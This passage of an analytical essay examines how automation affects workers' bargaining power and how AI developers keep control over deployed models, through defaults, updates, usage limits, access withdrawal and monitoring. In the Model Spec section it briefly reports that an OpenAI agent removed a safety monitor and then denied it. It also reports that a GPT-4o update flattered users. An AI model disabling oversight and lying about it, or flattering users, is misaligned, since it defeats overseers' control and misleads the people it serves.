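*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence that workers lose more to automation than the tasks themselves. It studies jobs that pay a premium, a wage above what the same person could earn elsewhere. Premiums can come from bargaining, licensing rules, workplace norms or an employer's wish to discourage slacking. Extra pay for scarce skills or dangerous work does not count as a premium.

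A wage premium makes a job an attractive target for automation. If a worker earns 65 but could produce only 40 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same job for 50, the firm saves 15 by installing the machine. The economy loses 10, because it spends 50 on a machine to free a worker whose next best work is worth 40. In the bargaining formula, the employer could use the machine as a threat and keep the worker at a lower wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead treat premiums as fixed, so a firm can avoid paying one only by automating.

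They looked for this effect in American data from 1980 to 2016. They first compared wages within detailed demographic groups and found that automation reduced pay most between the 70th and 95th percentiles of a group, as would happen if automation removed the best jobs open to that group. They then estimated directly which jobs paid premiums, using pay differences between industries and occupations, the wages people lost after being laid off, and how rarely people quit. Groups more exposed to automation had moved further out of high-premium jobs. On average, the jobs they lost had paid about 35% more than the workers' next best option.

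Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation. Lost wage premiums account for 10 percentage points of this, and lower demand for the groups' labour accounts for the other 42. They estimate that savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, but that 60–90% of this gain disappeared because firms had automated jobs to avoid paying these premiums.

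These estimates support the view that automation weakens workers. They provide much less evidence about who benefits, and none about whether developers do, because the model assumes that machines sell for what they cost to make. This assumption rules out profits for suppliers, the possibility that matters most for developers, but it is harmless for measuring what workers lost.

Some workers gain from automation. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed Dutch employees and their employers from 2009 to 2020. Where firms adopted robots, people in routine or replaceable manual jobs earned less and were less likely to be employed, while their colleagues in other jobs gained. About half of these effects reflected the kinds of people that robot-adopting firms hire. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the fall in labour's share of income contributed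 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The productivity effect in the task model makes this possible. A worker whose wage rises this way may still be easier to replace than before.

### Young workers and two kinds of AI use

Most of the automation in these studies involves robots and office software. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on generative AI in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They analyse records from ADP, a payroll company for American employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

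They find no general loss of jobs, but among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

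Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared automation with augmentation directly, using Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to estimate how far people in each occupation delegate tasks to AI or work through them with it. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the automation measure had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds. Augmentation, which they call complementary use, had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth 2.4 points higher. Newer usage data from late 2025 and early 2026 gave similar results.

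This fits the view that automation weakens workers and augmentation does not, but the evidence on pay is less clear. The bargaining formula predicts lower wages, yet base pay has changed little with exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that wages may be slow to adjust or that opposing effects may cancel out. Their data also leave out bonuses and company shares, which are large in many exposed occupations. The people who have lost the most bargaining power may be applicants whom nobody hired, and their loss would not appear in pay data.

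The most serious doubt is whether AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education in the sample going back to 2018, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fell from 18% to 9%. In the sample starting in 2021, it fell from 19% to 6% and was no longer statistically significant. They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range, because they think education is partly a channel for AI's effects. Language models are best at the kind of knowledge that schools and textbooks teach.

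Other researchers have raised further objections to the study. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the spread of remote work explained much of the apparent effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had only returned to their pre-pandemic position by late 2022 and have since fallen well below it. They add that the gap remains in their own data when they control for remote work. But the gap is much smaller in a large government survey, where the most exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

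The comparison of automation with augmentation has its own weakness, because it relies on how people use one company's model. If many Claude users delegate translation, translating counts as an automated occupation even if no employer has stopped hiring translators. Because all the conversations took place on a hosted model, they cannot show whether automation benefits developers more than augmentation does.

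### What a tool learned from the best workers

A tool can raise everyone's output and still weaken the bargaining power of some of the people who use it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for an American software company. An outside AI firm supplied an assistant that read each chat and suggested replies. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, so the system was assistive.

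The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced improved by about 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

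The assistant's training helps to explain this pattern. The AI firm took a version of OpenAI's GPT and trained it further on the company's past conversations, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant could learn from these how good agents ask questions or calm an angry customer, skills that are hard to write down, and suggest the same approach to beginners. Beginners retained some of what they learned. When the software failed and suggestions stopped, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it arrived.

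In the bargaining formula, *y* rises for a new agent, who can then ask for more. For a top agent, *y* barely changes, while *f* rises because the company can get similar work from somebody with two months' experience. The tool, which was trained on top performers' conversations, may therefore have reduced their bargaining power even though it took none of their tasks. This is only a prediction, since the researchers had no data on individual wages. Managers told them that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's pay, usually for meeting targets such as the number of chats per hour. Faster agents would earn more if the company left the targets unchanged, but might earn nothing extra if it raised them.

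The best agents also followed the suggestions more closely over time, although doing so made their work slightly worse. If they contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for the data they provide. Acemoglu and colleagues favour stronger legal protection, and list "discouraging expertise theft" among nine proposals for making AI more useful to workers.

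*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt top performers' routines. Alibaba's chats were shorter and more standardised than the American company's, so the problem is probably not limited to one workplace.

Three companies stood to gain from what the American firm's agents knew: their employer, the AI firm that sold it the assistant, and OpenAI, which developed the underlying model. The employer had some leverage over the AI firm through its budget, which covered a fixed number of licences. Once agents had taken them all, nobody else received the assistant until one of those agents left.

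### Unions and the rules of bargaining

Some economists think this attention to technology is misplaced. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, published by the Economic Policy Institute in 2024, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that political decisions caused American workers to lose ground. The institute, a Washington think tank that supports stronger unions, blames the decline of unions, the falling real value of the federal minimum wage and policies that tolerated higher unemployment. If technology were responsible, Bivens and Zipperer argue, workers should do worst when productivity grows fastest. But in those periods unemployment has been lower, and wage growth has been faster and more widely shared.

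In the formula, unions raise β, workers' share of the surplus, while unemployment benefits and plentiful jobs raise *b*, their fallback. The Economic Policy Institute therefore recommends better social insurance, fewer obstacles to organising and low unemployment. In May 2026 Bivens and Zipperer still described their alarm about AI as "pretty low" (Economic Policy Institute, 2026). They considered the direct studies of AI and jobs fairly neutral and suspected some companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes.

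Their argument about productivity works better against the fear of mass unemployment than against Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings. If firms automate jobs mainly to avoid paying wage premiums, workers can lose a lot while productivity hardly grows. But these premiums often exist because of unions, norms or regulation, so the findings are consistent with institutions being important.

*Automation and occupational wage trends* estimates that if American union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, earnings in the most routine occupations might have kept pace with those in low-paid occupations until 2015 instead of falling behind. It also finds that such wage gains may increasingly lead to job losses in those occupations. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper by Brynjolfsson and others that found a similar trade-off, in which minimum wage increases accelerate the adoption of industrial robots.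 Institutions such as unions and minimum wages can protect pay, but they also make machines more attractive to employers unless workers have some say over how employers use the machines.

In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a say in how studios use AI. After a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America and the studios agreed to a contract under which AI-produced material does not count as literary or source material. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated text, and cannot require writers to use AI. Writers may use it if the studio consents. Without these terms, a studio could have generated a first draft and offered a writer a smaller fee to revise it. The contract made that a less useful fallback for the studio without banning the technology. It applied whether a studio got its AI from an outside developer or from its own engineers.

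The guild's contract limits what deployers may do to workers. It does not protect deployers from developers, and neither would the Economic Policy Institute's main proposals, which concern the balance between employers and staff. Bivens and Zipperer said that if AI did cause unprecedented job losses, the benefits would go to whoever owned the AI "or the businesses whose capital has become much more productive". Which of the two gains more depends on how easily a business can replace its AI supplier.

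### Changing suppliers

An employer that has automated a job negotiates with the developer much as it once negotiated with the worker. In the earlier example, the employer bought a machine worth 110 for just under 50 because it could have hired a worker instead. A few years later, the workers have moved to other jobs and nobody is training new ones. If the employer's only alternative is to leave the work undone, which is worth 10, the developer can raise the price to almost 100. If a rival offers an equally good machine for 30, and switching costs nothing, the developer cannot charge more than 30. The employer's power over workers can therefore become the developer's power over the employer, but only if the employer has no good alternative to that developer.

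For some tasks, another model would do about as well. The invoice system, for example, worked equally well with an open-weight model and a hosted one. The call-centre assistant would have been harder to replace, because a new supplier would have needed the company's past conversations to train on, and the original supplier had put every agent through a three-hour course that only two of its employees could teach. So the deployer of an automated system may be freer to change suppliers than the deployer of an assistive one.

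Surveys suggest that companies keep several suppliers available but seldom leave the one they have. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in 2025 that 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed their model supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some said switching was becoming harder as they built longer automated workflows, because instructions and safeguards tuned for one model may not work with another. This gives some support to the claim about automation, since a company that hands over a long chain of tasks has more to rebuild if it changes supplier.

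Both surveys come from firms that have invested in the industry, and low rates of switching are hard to interpret. Customers may stay because switching is too difficult, or because the supplier keeps its prices low and its models good for fear of losing them. The threat of losing customers to a rival can restrain a developer even if nobody switches, just as the threat of automation can hold down wages even if no machine is installed.

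A deployer that can easily switch developers is still better protected against high prices than against unwanted changes to the model. It will see a price rise on its next bill and can compare the new price with a competitor's offer. But if a developer changes how a hosted model assesses loan applications, the lender may not notice until the model has assessed thousands of them.

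## What it means for a developer to control a system's decisions

The lender could try to prevent such surprises by contract. It might ask the developer to announce every new version in advance, or to keep the old one running for a year. But the two companies cannot list everything that might matter later. If a new version treats past bankruptcies more harshly, or a court rules that the model disadvantages some group of applicants, the contract might not settle who decides how to respond.

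### Who decides when the contract runs out

Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that owning an asset means having the right to decide how to use it in every situation the contract leaves open, and they called these rights residual rights of control. If the lender rents access to a hosted model and the contract does not mention bankruptcies, the developer decides how the model treats them, because it owns the model and usually the servers. A lender with its own copy of the model can decide for itself, as far as the licence allows.

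Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to many people and many assets. They defined ownership solely as the right to exclude others from using an asset, which gives the owner influence over everyone who needs it for their work. For example, a lender that cannot assess applications without a particular model has a reason to follow the developer's wishes even on matters the contract doesn't cover.

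Residual control also affects what people are willing to invest. Suppose the lender could spend 25 on adapting its procedures to one hosted model, and the adaptation would be worth 40 with that model and nothing without it. Once the lender has spent the money, the developer can demand new terms. If they split the 40 equally, the lender gets 20, less than the 25 it spent, so a lender that foresees this will not adapt its procedures. With its own copy of the model, it would keep all 40. A long fixed-price contract would also help, but only against the problems it covers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the same theory in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* to ask whether AI moves decisions from local managers to headquarters.

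Instructions to an AI system have gaps. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the difficulty of specifying a system's goals to the incompleteness of contracts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example in which a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. The user never said whether deleting was allowed. What a model does in such a gap depends largely on its training, so even a deployer with an excellent contract leaves many small choices to the developer. The developer does not fully control these choices either, because training can produce behaviour that its designers did not foresee, as Hadfield and Koh emphasise.

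### Formal and real authority

Contracts and ownership determine who has the right to decide. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) called this right formal authority and distinguished it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a manager and a subordinate consider several projects, some disastrous, so anyone without information would rather do nothing than pick one at random. The manager learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The manager chooses the project if informed, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, as long as their interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

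Suppose a reviewer at a bank receives 1,000 recommendations from an AI system, examines 10% of them independently and approves the rest unread. *E* is 0.1, and *e* is 1 because the system always makes a recommendation. The reviewer has formal authority over all 1,000 decisions, but the system has real authority over 900 of them. The reviewer has real authority over the other 100, even if the reviewer agrees with the system every time.

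The reviewer can always start reading more, which restrains the recommender somewhat, depending on the size of the change. If an update alters 50 of the 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer examines a random tenth of the cases, the chance of missing every altered one is less than 1%. If the update alters only 10, the chance is about 35%. Even a reviewer who sees an altered recommendation may find it reasonable, because the page doesn't show what the previous version would have recommended. Examining the riskiest cases instead of a random tenth would probably catch more of the mistakes that matter, for the same effort.

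In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate is a person with their own preferences. When software makes the recommendations, real authority over the 900 decisions lies with whoever determines what it recommends, who may not be the model's developer. If a bank's own analysts trained the system on the bank's records, authority has only moved from one department to another. In the German credit case, SCHUFA calculated the score by a secret method, so real authority lay largely outside the bank.

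### Prediction and judgement

A recommendation usually combines prediction and judgement, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguished in their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*. Prediction uses the available information to estimate what the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Judgement determines how much each possible outcome matters.

Suppose a loan earns the bank 10 if the borrower repays and costs it 90 if the borrower defaults. If the model predicts a default with probability *p*, lending is worthwhile when

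10(1 − *p*) > 90*p*,

which means when *p* is below 10%. A manager who thinks that keeping a reliable customer is worth another 5 would replace the 10 with 15 and lend up to a risk of about 14%. Both managers can use exactly the same predictions. If 60 of the next 1,000 applicants fall between the two thresholds, whoever chose the threshold decided those 60 cases before anybody applied. The same person also made part of the other 940 decisions, because a score leads to a loan or a refusal only in combination with a threshold.

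When a decision is automated, the developer, the deployer or both still exercise judgement, but they do so earlier and for many cases at once. Upstart's lending partners keep some of that judgement by setting their own underwriting standards. But a deployer that sets the threshold can still lose control of the outcome. Suppose a bank rejects applicants whose predicted risk is above 10%. If a model update raises every predicted risk by two percentage points, applicants who were at 9% will now be rejected, although the bank has changed nothing.

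Chatbots make the separation harder to maintain. A manager who asks whether an employee deserves a promotion may get an answer that weighs sales figures against, say, helpfulness to colleagues. If the manager does not specify the weights, the model's training and the developer's instructions largely determine them.

### Five powers after deployment

Once a system is in use, its developer may be able to set its default behaviour, change that behaviour by update, limit what deployers may use it for, withdraw access, and see how deployers use it. Companies exercised each of these powers in 2025 or 2026.

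OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and the revision illustrates the power over defaults. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". It reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, the businesses that build applications direct the model within them, and users direct it within whatever room remains. (OpenAI calls those businesses "developers", but in relation to OpenAI's models they are deployers or downstream providers.)

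Customers can change most of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that firm limits apply only where OpenAI considers them necessary to protect people. But only OpenAI decides which rules are firm. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec remains the sole source of root-level instructions, which no customer can override. The revision moved a principle about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. This may make little practical difference, but OpenAI made the change for everyone at once. The company had written in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it did not want control over AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". Letting customers override defaults serves that aim, but it only helps those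 who know a default exists and want something different.

Writing down a default does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that the company had said a week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

A developer can quickly change a deployed system's behaviour by updating it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Within three days the company had changed the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation and begun restoring the previous version. Hadfield and Koh mention such instructions, along with filters, as ways of modifying a model's final output. A developer can therefore change a system's behaviour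 without retraining it. ChatGPT's users had no say in the update or its reversal. Businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models have somewhat more protection, because they can often choose a dated version and keep it until OpenAI retires it.

Developers also limit what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's usage policies effective 29 October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment, housing and insurance without human review. Under those terms, a bank could not have used OpenAI's models to approve loans without any loan officer, as Upstart's partners mostly do. A system may therefore be assistive because its developer requires it to be, although it is harder for OpenAI to ensure that the reviewer actually examines anything. Some limits are technical as well as contractual. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots,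 go through a separate check before they act, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and users can add their own rules. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department also centred on permitted uses.

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all direct access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models from one customer, Windsurf, which made a programming tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The withdrawal fits Hart and Moore's description of ownership as the right to exclude. It also shows the limits of that right, since Windsurf could still buy some access to Claude through other hosts and its users could connect their own Anthropic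 accounts. Anthropic restored direct access in July, after a different company, Cognition, agreed to buy Windsurf.

Seeing how customers use a system doesn't change any decision by itself, but it tells the developer when and against whom to use its other powers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had discovered a group using its programming tool Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, and that it believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company could reconstruct the operation well enough to estimate that AI had done 80–90% of the work, and it banned the accounts. It would have learned little if the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers. Anthropic can also see how honest customers use its systems, which let it estimate how many of its business transcripts showed automation. Some businesses, however, negotiate contracts under which the developer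 keeps no record of their data.

### Which powers survive a download

A deployer that downloads a model instead of using it on the developer's servers takes over most of these powers.

| Power | Developer hosts the model | Deployer downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Set default behaviour | Yes | Yes, until the deployer modifies the model |
| Change it by update | Yes, sometimes after a delay | Only if the deployer installs the new version |
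| Limit permitted uses | Through terms, filters and account bans | Through the licence, which is hard to enforce |
| Withdraw access | Yes | No practical means |
| See how deployers use it | Usually, unless a contract prevents it | Only if the deployer shares the information |

Once others can download a model, the power its developer best retains is the power to set defaults, because modifying the model takes skill, data and computing power. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, observe that individual users can often do little more than adjust their instructions, while better-resourced users can build or customise systems. Many deployers will therefore run a downloaded model much as its developer released it. For example, the developer's decision about how the model should treat an ambiguous invoice may affect a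 firm's accounts for years.

That influence is fixed, however, as with Alibaba's model on the firm's own server. A licence gives the developer somewhat more influence. The developer can forbid certain uses and sue a company that ignores the terms, but only if it finds out about the violation.

A deployer that uses an open-weight model through another company's servers is free of the developer's control but still partly under the host's, because the host can cut off its access and can often see how it uses the model. But the deployer can move to another host that offers the same model, whereas a customer of a closed model can move only to a host that the developer has authorised.

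### Developers as shadow principals

In law, as *AI Agents are not ready* summarises it, an agency relationship arises when a principal wants an agent to act on their behalf, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. An estate agent who sells a house for its owner is an agent in this sense. An AI system that books travel or negotiates purchases for a user looks similar, with the user as its principal.

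In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, the legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) argues that the companies that design, build and market AI agents are "shadow principals", with "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the agents do for their users. Suppose a user tells an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for less than €150 a night. The user chooses the city and the budget, but the developer's training and defaults may affect which websites the agent consults, whether it asks before paying, and which of two similar hotels it prefers. The user sees the booking but can't easily tell which of these choices the developer influenced.

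This influence is incomplete because the user can give more precise instructions, reject the hotel or stop using the agent. Lee argues that existing agency law cannot deal adequately with a party in the developer's position, but that lawyers should adapt its tools rather than abandon them.

Stocker and Lehr used the same term a few months earlier for a wider group that includes platform providers and advertisers. They worry that users under an illusion of "exclusive control" over their agents will take no precautions. Their argument, like Lee's, is about who can influence an agent. It does not show how often developers use that influence against users, and Stocker and Lehr say that answering such questions will require better ways of measuring what agents do. Defaults can serve the user well, as when an agent asks for confirmation before it spends money.

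"Shadow principal" therefore describes the developer of a hosted agent fairly well, as long as the term doesn't imply bad intentions. It fits the developer of a downloaded model less well. That developer influences the model only through past choices and can no longer instruct or dismiss it, and those two powers are most of what the law means by control.

### Control over a tool

A manufacturer can have much power over a machine without controlling the decisions of the people who use it. The American tractor manufacturer John Deere makes the only software that can carry out every electronic repair on its equipment. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two states, later joined by three more, sued Deere for supplying the full version only to its authorised dealers. The FTC said this made repairs slower and more expensive for farmers. Deere called the lawsuit baseless and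 argued that it could not monopolise repair services it did not directly provide (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*).

The parties filed a settlement on 8 July 2026. For ten years, Deere would have to offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. These include the ability to clear fault codes, reprogram electronic parts and restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere would have to let them diagnose and reprogram machines offline by 31 December 2026, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*. The order becomes binding when the judge signs it, and the FTC lists the case as pending. A separate settlement, in which Deere would pay farmers $99 million, goes to a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027, according to Western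 Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

The Deere dispute is mainly about control over a tool. Deere could influence whether a broken tractor worked in time for the harvest, but the farmer still decided what to plant and when to harvest it. Similarly, a manager who loses access to a chatbot can still decide about promotions. But switching off an automated lending system also stops its decisions, and the bank may have nobody left who can assess applications.

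Software can turn a tool into something that makes decisions. Deere's See & Spray system uses cameras to distinguish weeds from crops and sprays herbicide only where it finds weeds. Changing how the software recognises weeds would change where the machine sprays, even if the farmer changed no settings. The right to repair the machine does not include a right to change that behaviour. St. James notes in *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window* that the farmers' settlement limits modifications to core software and factory performance settings. Farmers could therefore gain control over repairs while Deere kept much of its control over the software's behaviour.

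### Reach

The five powers describe how strongly a developer can affect the decisions of a particular system. Reach is the number of decisions, across all deployers, that one developer's choices affect. A decision counts towards reach if the developer's choices play any part in it, even if the outcome would have been the same without them.

Suppose one developer supplies an automated system to a single lender that handles 10,000 applications a year, and an update would reverse a fifth of the outcomes. Another developer runs a chatbot that people consult on 20 million decisions a year, and an update would reverse one in 10,000. Both updates would reverse 2,000 decisions a year, because the chatbot's developer reaches 2,000 times as many decisions but has only 1/2,000 as much influence on each.

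These situations also differ in how likely people are to notice the change and how much control the developer has over each person. The lender would probably notice that its refusals had jumped, and it could complain, change suppliers or sue. Its applicants would be almost entirely subject to the developer's choices while they dealt with that lender. Hardly any chatbot users would have reason to suspect a change, because each makes only a few of the affected decisions and most of those come out as before. But if the chatbot became slightly more persuasive, and its update reversed one decision in 1,000, the number of reversed decisions would rise to 20,000, twice as many decisions as the lender makes in a year.

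Weak influences on many decisions are also less likely to cancel out when they come from one source. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what they want. These mistakes need not distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but they no longer cancel out if many agents lean towards the same marketplace. A single developer's default can produce this shared lean. When OpenAI explained the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all.

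## The argument that automation concentrates decisions, premise by premise

A developer's reach depends on how many people use its systems, so a popular chatbot that replaces nobody can reach more decisions than an automated lending system. Anyone who thinks automation in particular concentrates decisions therefore needs another reason. The best-developed one is that automation moves knowledge from workers to machines that somebody else owns.

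### From knowledge to control

Brynjolfsson sets out this reasoning in *The Turing Trap*. Most economically valuable knowledge used to exist only in people's heads, and nobody could hold more than a small fraction of what it takes to run even a medium-sized business. Companies therefore had to spread knowledge among many people, which also spread power. A worker's knowledge is also what economists call an inalienable asset. She can't hand it over, because nobody else can know everything she knows and the law doesn't let her transfer ownership of it. If a company cannot do without that knowledge, she can ask for more money and for "a voice in decision-making".

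Digital knowledge is different, because people can buy, sell and accumulate it. Applied to the companies that develop AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Useful knowledge in workers' heads gives them a say in decisions.
2. Automation turns that knowledge into something that can be owned and copied.
3. Whoever owns it gains residual control, the right to decide whatever contracts leave open.
4. That owner is the developer.
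5. Augmentation leaves the knowledge with the workers.

Brynjolfsson does not argue for the fourth premise, but without it the conclusion is about the owners of machines in general.

Brynjolfsson calls the result a trap because he thinks it would be hard to escape. A fully automated economy could share its output widely, but people who weren't needed for production would struggle to stop a later government or owner from taking their share away. He compares this with free trade. Economists had recommended using the gains from trade to compensate people who lost their jobs, but in his account the winners broke the bargain once they became powerful.

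He also thinks that American tax law pushes companies towards automation. Suppose two companies each use AI to make a profit of $1 billion, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the first pays wages, on which the government also collects payroll and income taxes. This difference may help explain why automation spreads, but it has no bearing on who controls the machines.

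### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig developed a formal version of the argument in response to a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to put into words. A shopkeeper might know, for instance, about surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether Hayek's argument still holds if AI can collect and process such knowledge centrally.

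The model has two local managers and a headquarters, such as the managers of two cafés and the head office of their chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds according to what each adds to the others' work.

Each party's share is its Shapley value, which is the average of what its arrival adds over all the possible orders in which the three could arrive at a meeting. A manager arrives last in a third of the orders and joins headquarters alone in a sixth. In the other half, she arrives before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone, because the model does not allow the two managers to team up without headquarters.

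Two numbers then determine who should own the cafés. The coordination gain, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value of her effort that she could realise without headquarters, from 0 to 1. Suppose a little extra effort adds 1 when a manager works with headquarters and only her own café. If she owns the café, the effort earns her 1/6 from the cases where she joins headquarters and α/2 from the cases where she is on her own. If headquarters owns both cafés, she earns λ/6 from joining it and nothing on her own. What she earns by arriving last is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make an effort if

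λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total above this threshold. If a manager could realise half the value of her effort on her own, α is 0.5 and λ must exceed 2.5, but if she could realise none of it, any gain from coordination is enough.

This calculation assumes that headquarters can run the cafés without knowing what the managers know. If only a café's manager knows how to run it profitably, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café whose manager is absent, and λ drops out. Central ownership then only takes away the manager's fallback, so local ownership is always better, which is Hayek's conclusion in a model of a firm. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can acquire it along with the café, and the comparison between λ and α applies again.

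AI can also help headquarters to cope with more information. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* of their cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For ten managers who could each realise half the value of their effort alone, the threshold falls steeply as headquarters' capacity grows.

| Cafés headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
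| 2 of 10 | 8.1 |
| 5 of 10 | 3.2 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.6 |

Central ownership is better above the threshold, but it can also be better below it, for example if headquarters' own investment is especially valuable. A value below the threshold therefore doesn't show that managers should keep their cafés. "Better" here also means higher total output, and a manager can be worse off under an arrangement that produces more, because she no longer has a café to fall back on.

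### Cookies, satellites and chain stores

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early support for the model in American retailing. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies developed a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to emphasise, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's responsibility was to "execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 it had a system that automatically generated restocking orders for each store. Managers at headquarters, not in the stores, decided what each outlet would sell.

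These cases support the idea that decisions move to the centre when information does, but neither company had to remove people from the final step to centralise its decisions. At Mrs. Fields, the system automated the store manager's planning while staff still mixed and baked the dough, much as a technician follows the directions of the imaginary Aviation Maintenance Automator. At Walmart, the technology gave people at headquarters information that had previously been available only in the stores.

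The broader figures measure firm size. Independent single-location retailers accounted for roughly half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research linking heavy spending on information technology to larger firms and more concentrated industries. All this is consistent with their model, but firm size doesn't establish how centralised decisions are, because a large chain can leave many decisions to its stores and a small firm can decide everything at the top. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose testing whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise decisions.

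Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. Some skills are hard to record, and machines trained on common cases may fail on rare ones. Communication takes time, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Laws can require a human to oversee a decision, and people may want a human judge even if a machine would do as well. In their slides for the workshop where they presented the work, they replied that the point about skills and rare cases "fights the premise of the workshop". That reply was reasonable at a workshop about AI that could do all cognitive work, but it is much weaker when applied to the systems companies already use.

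### Knowledge without a say

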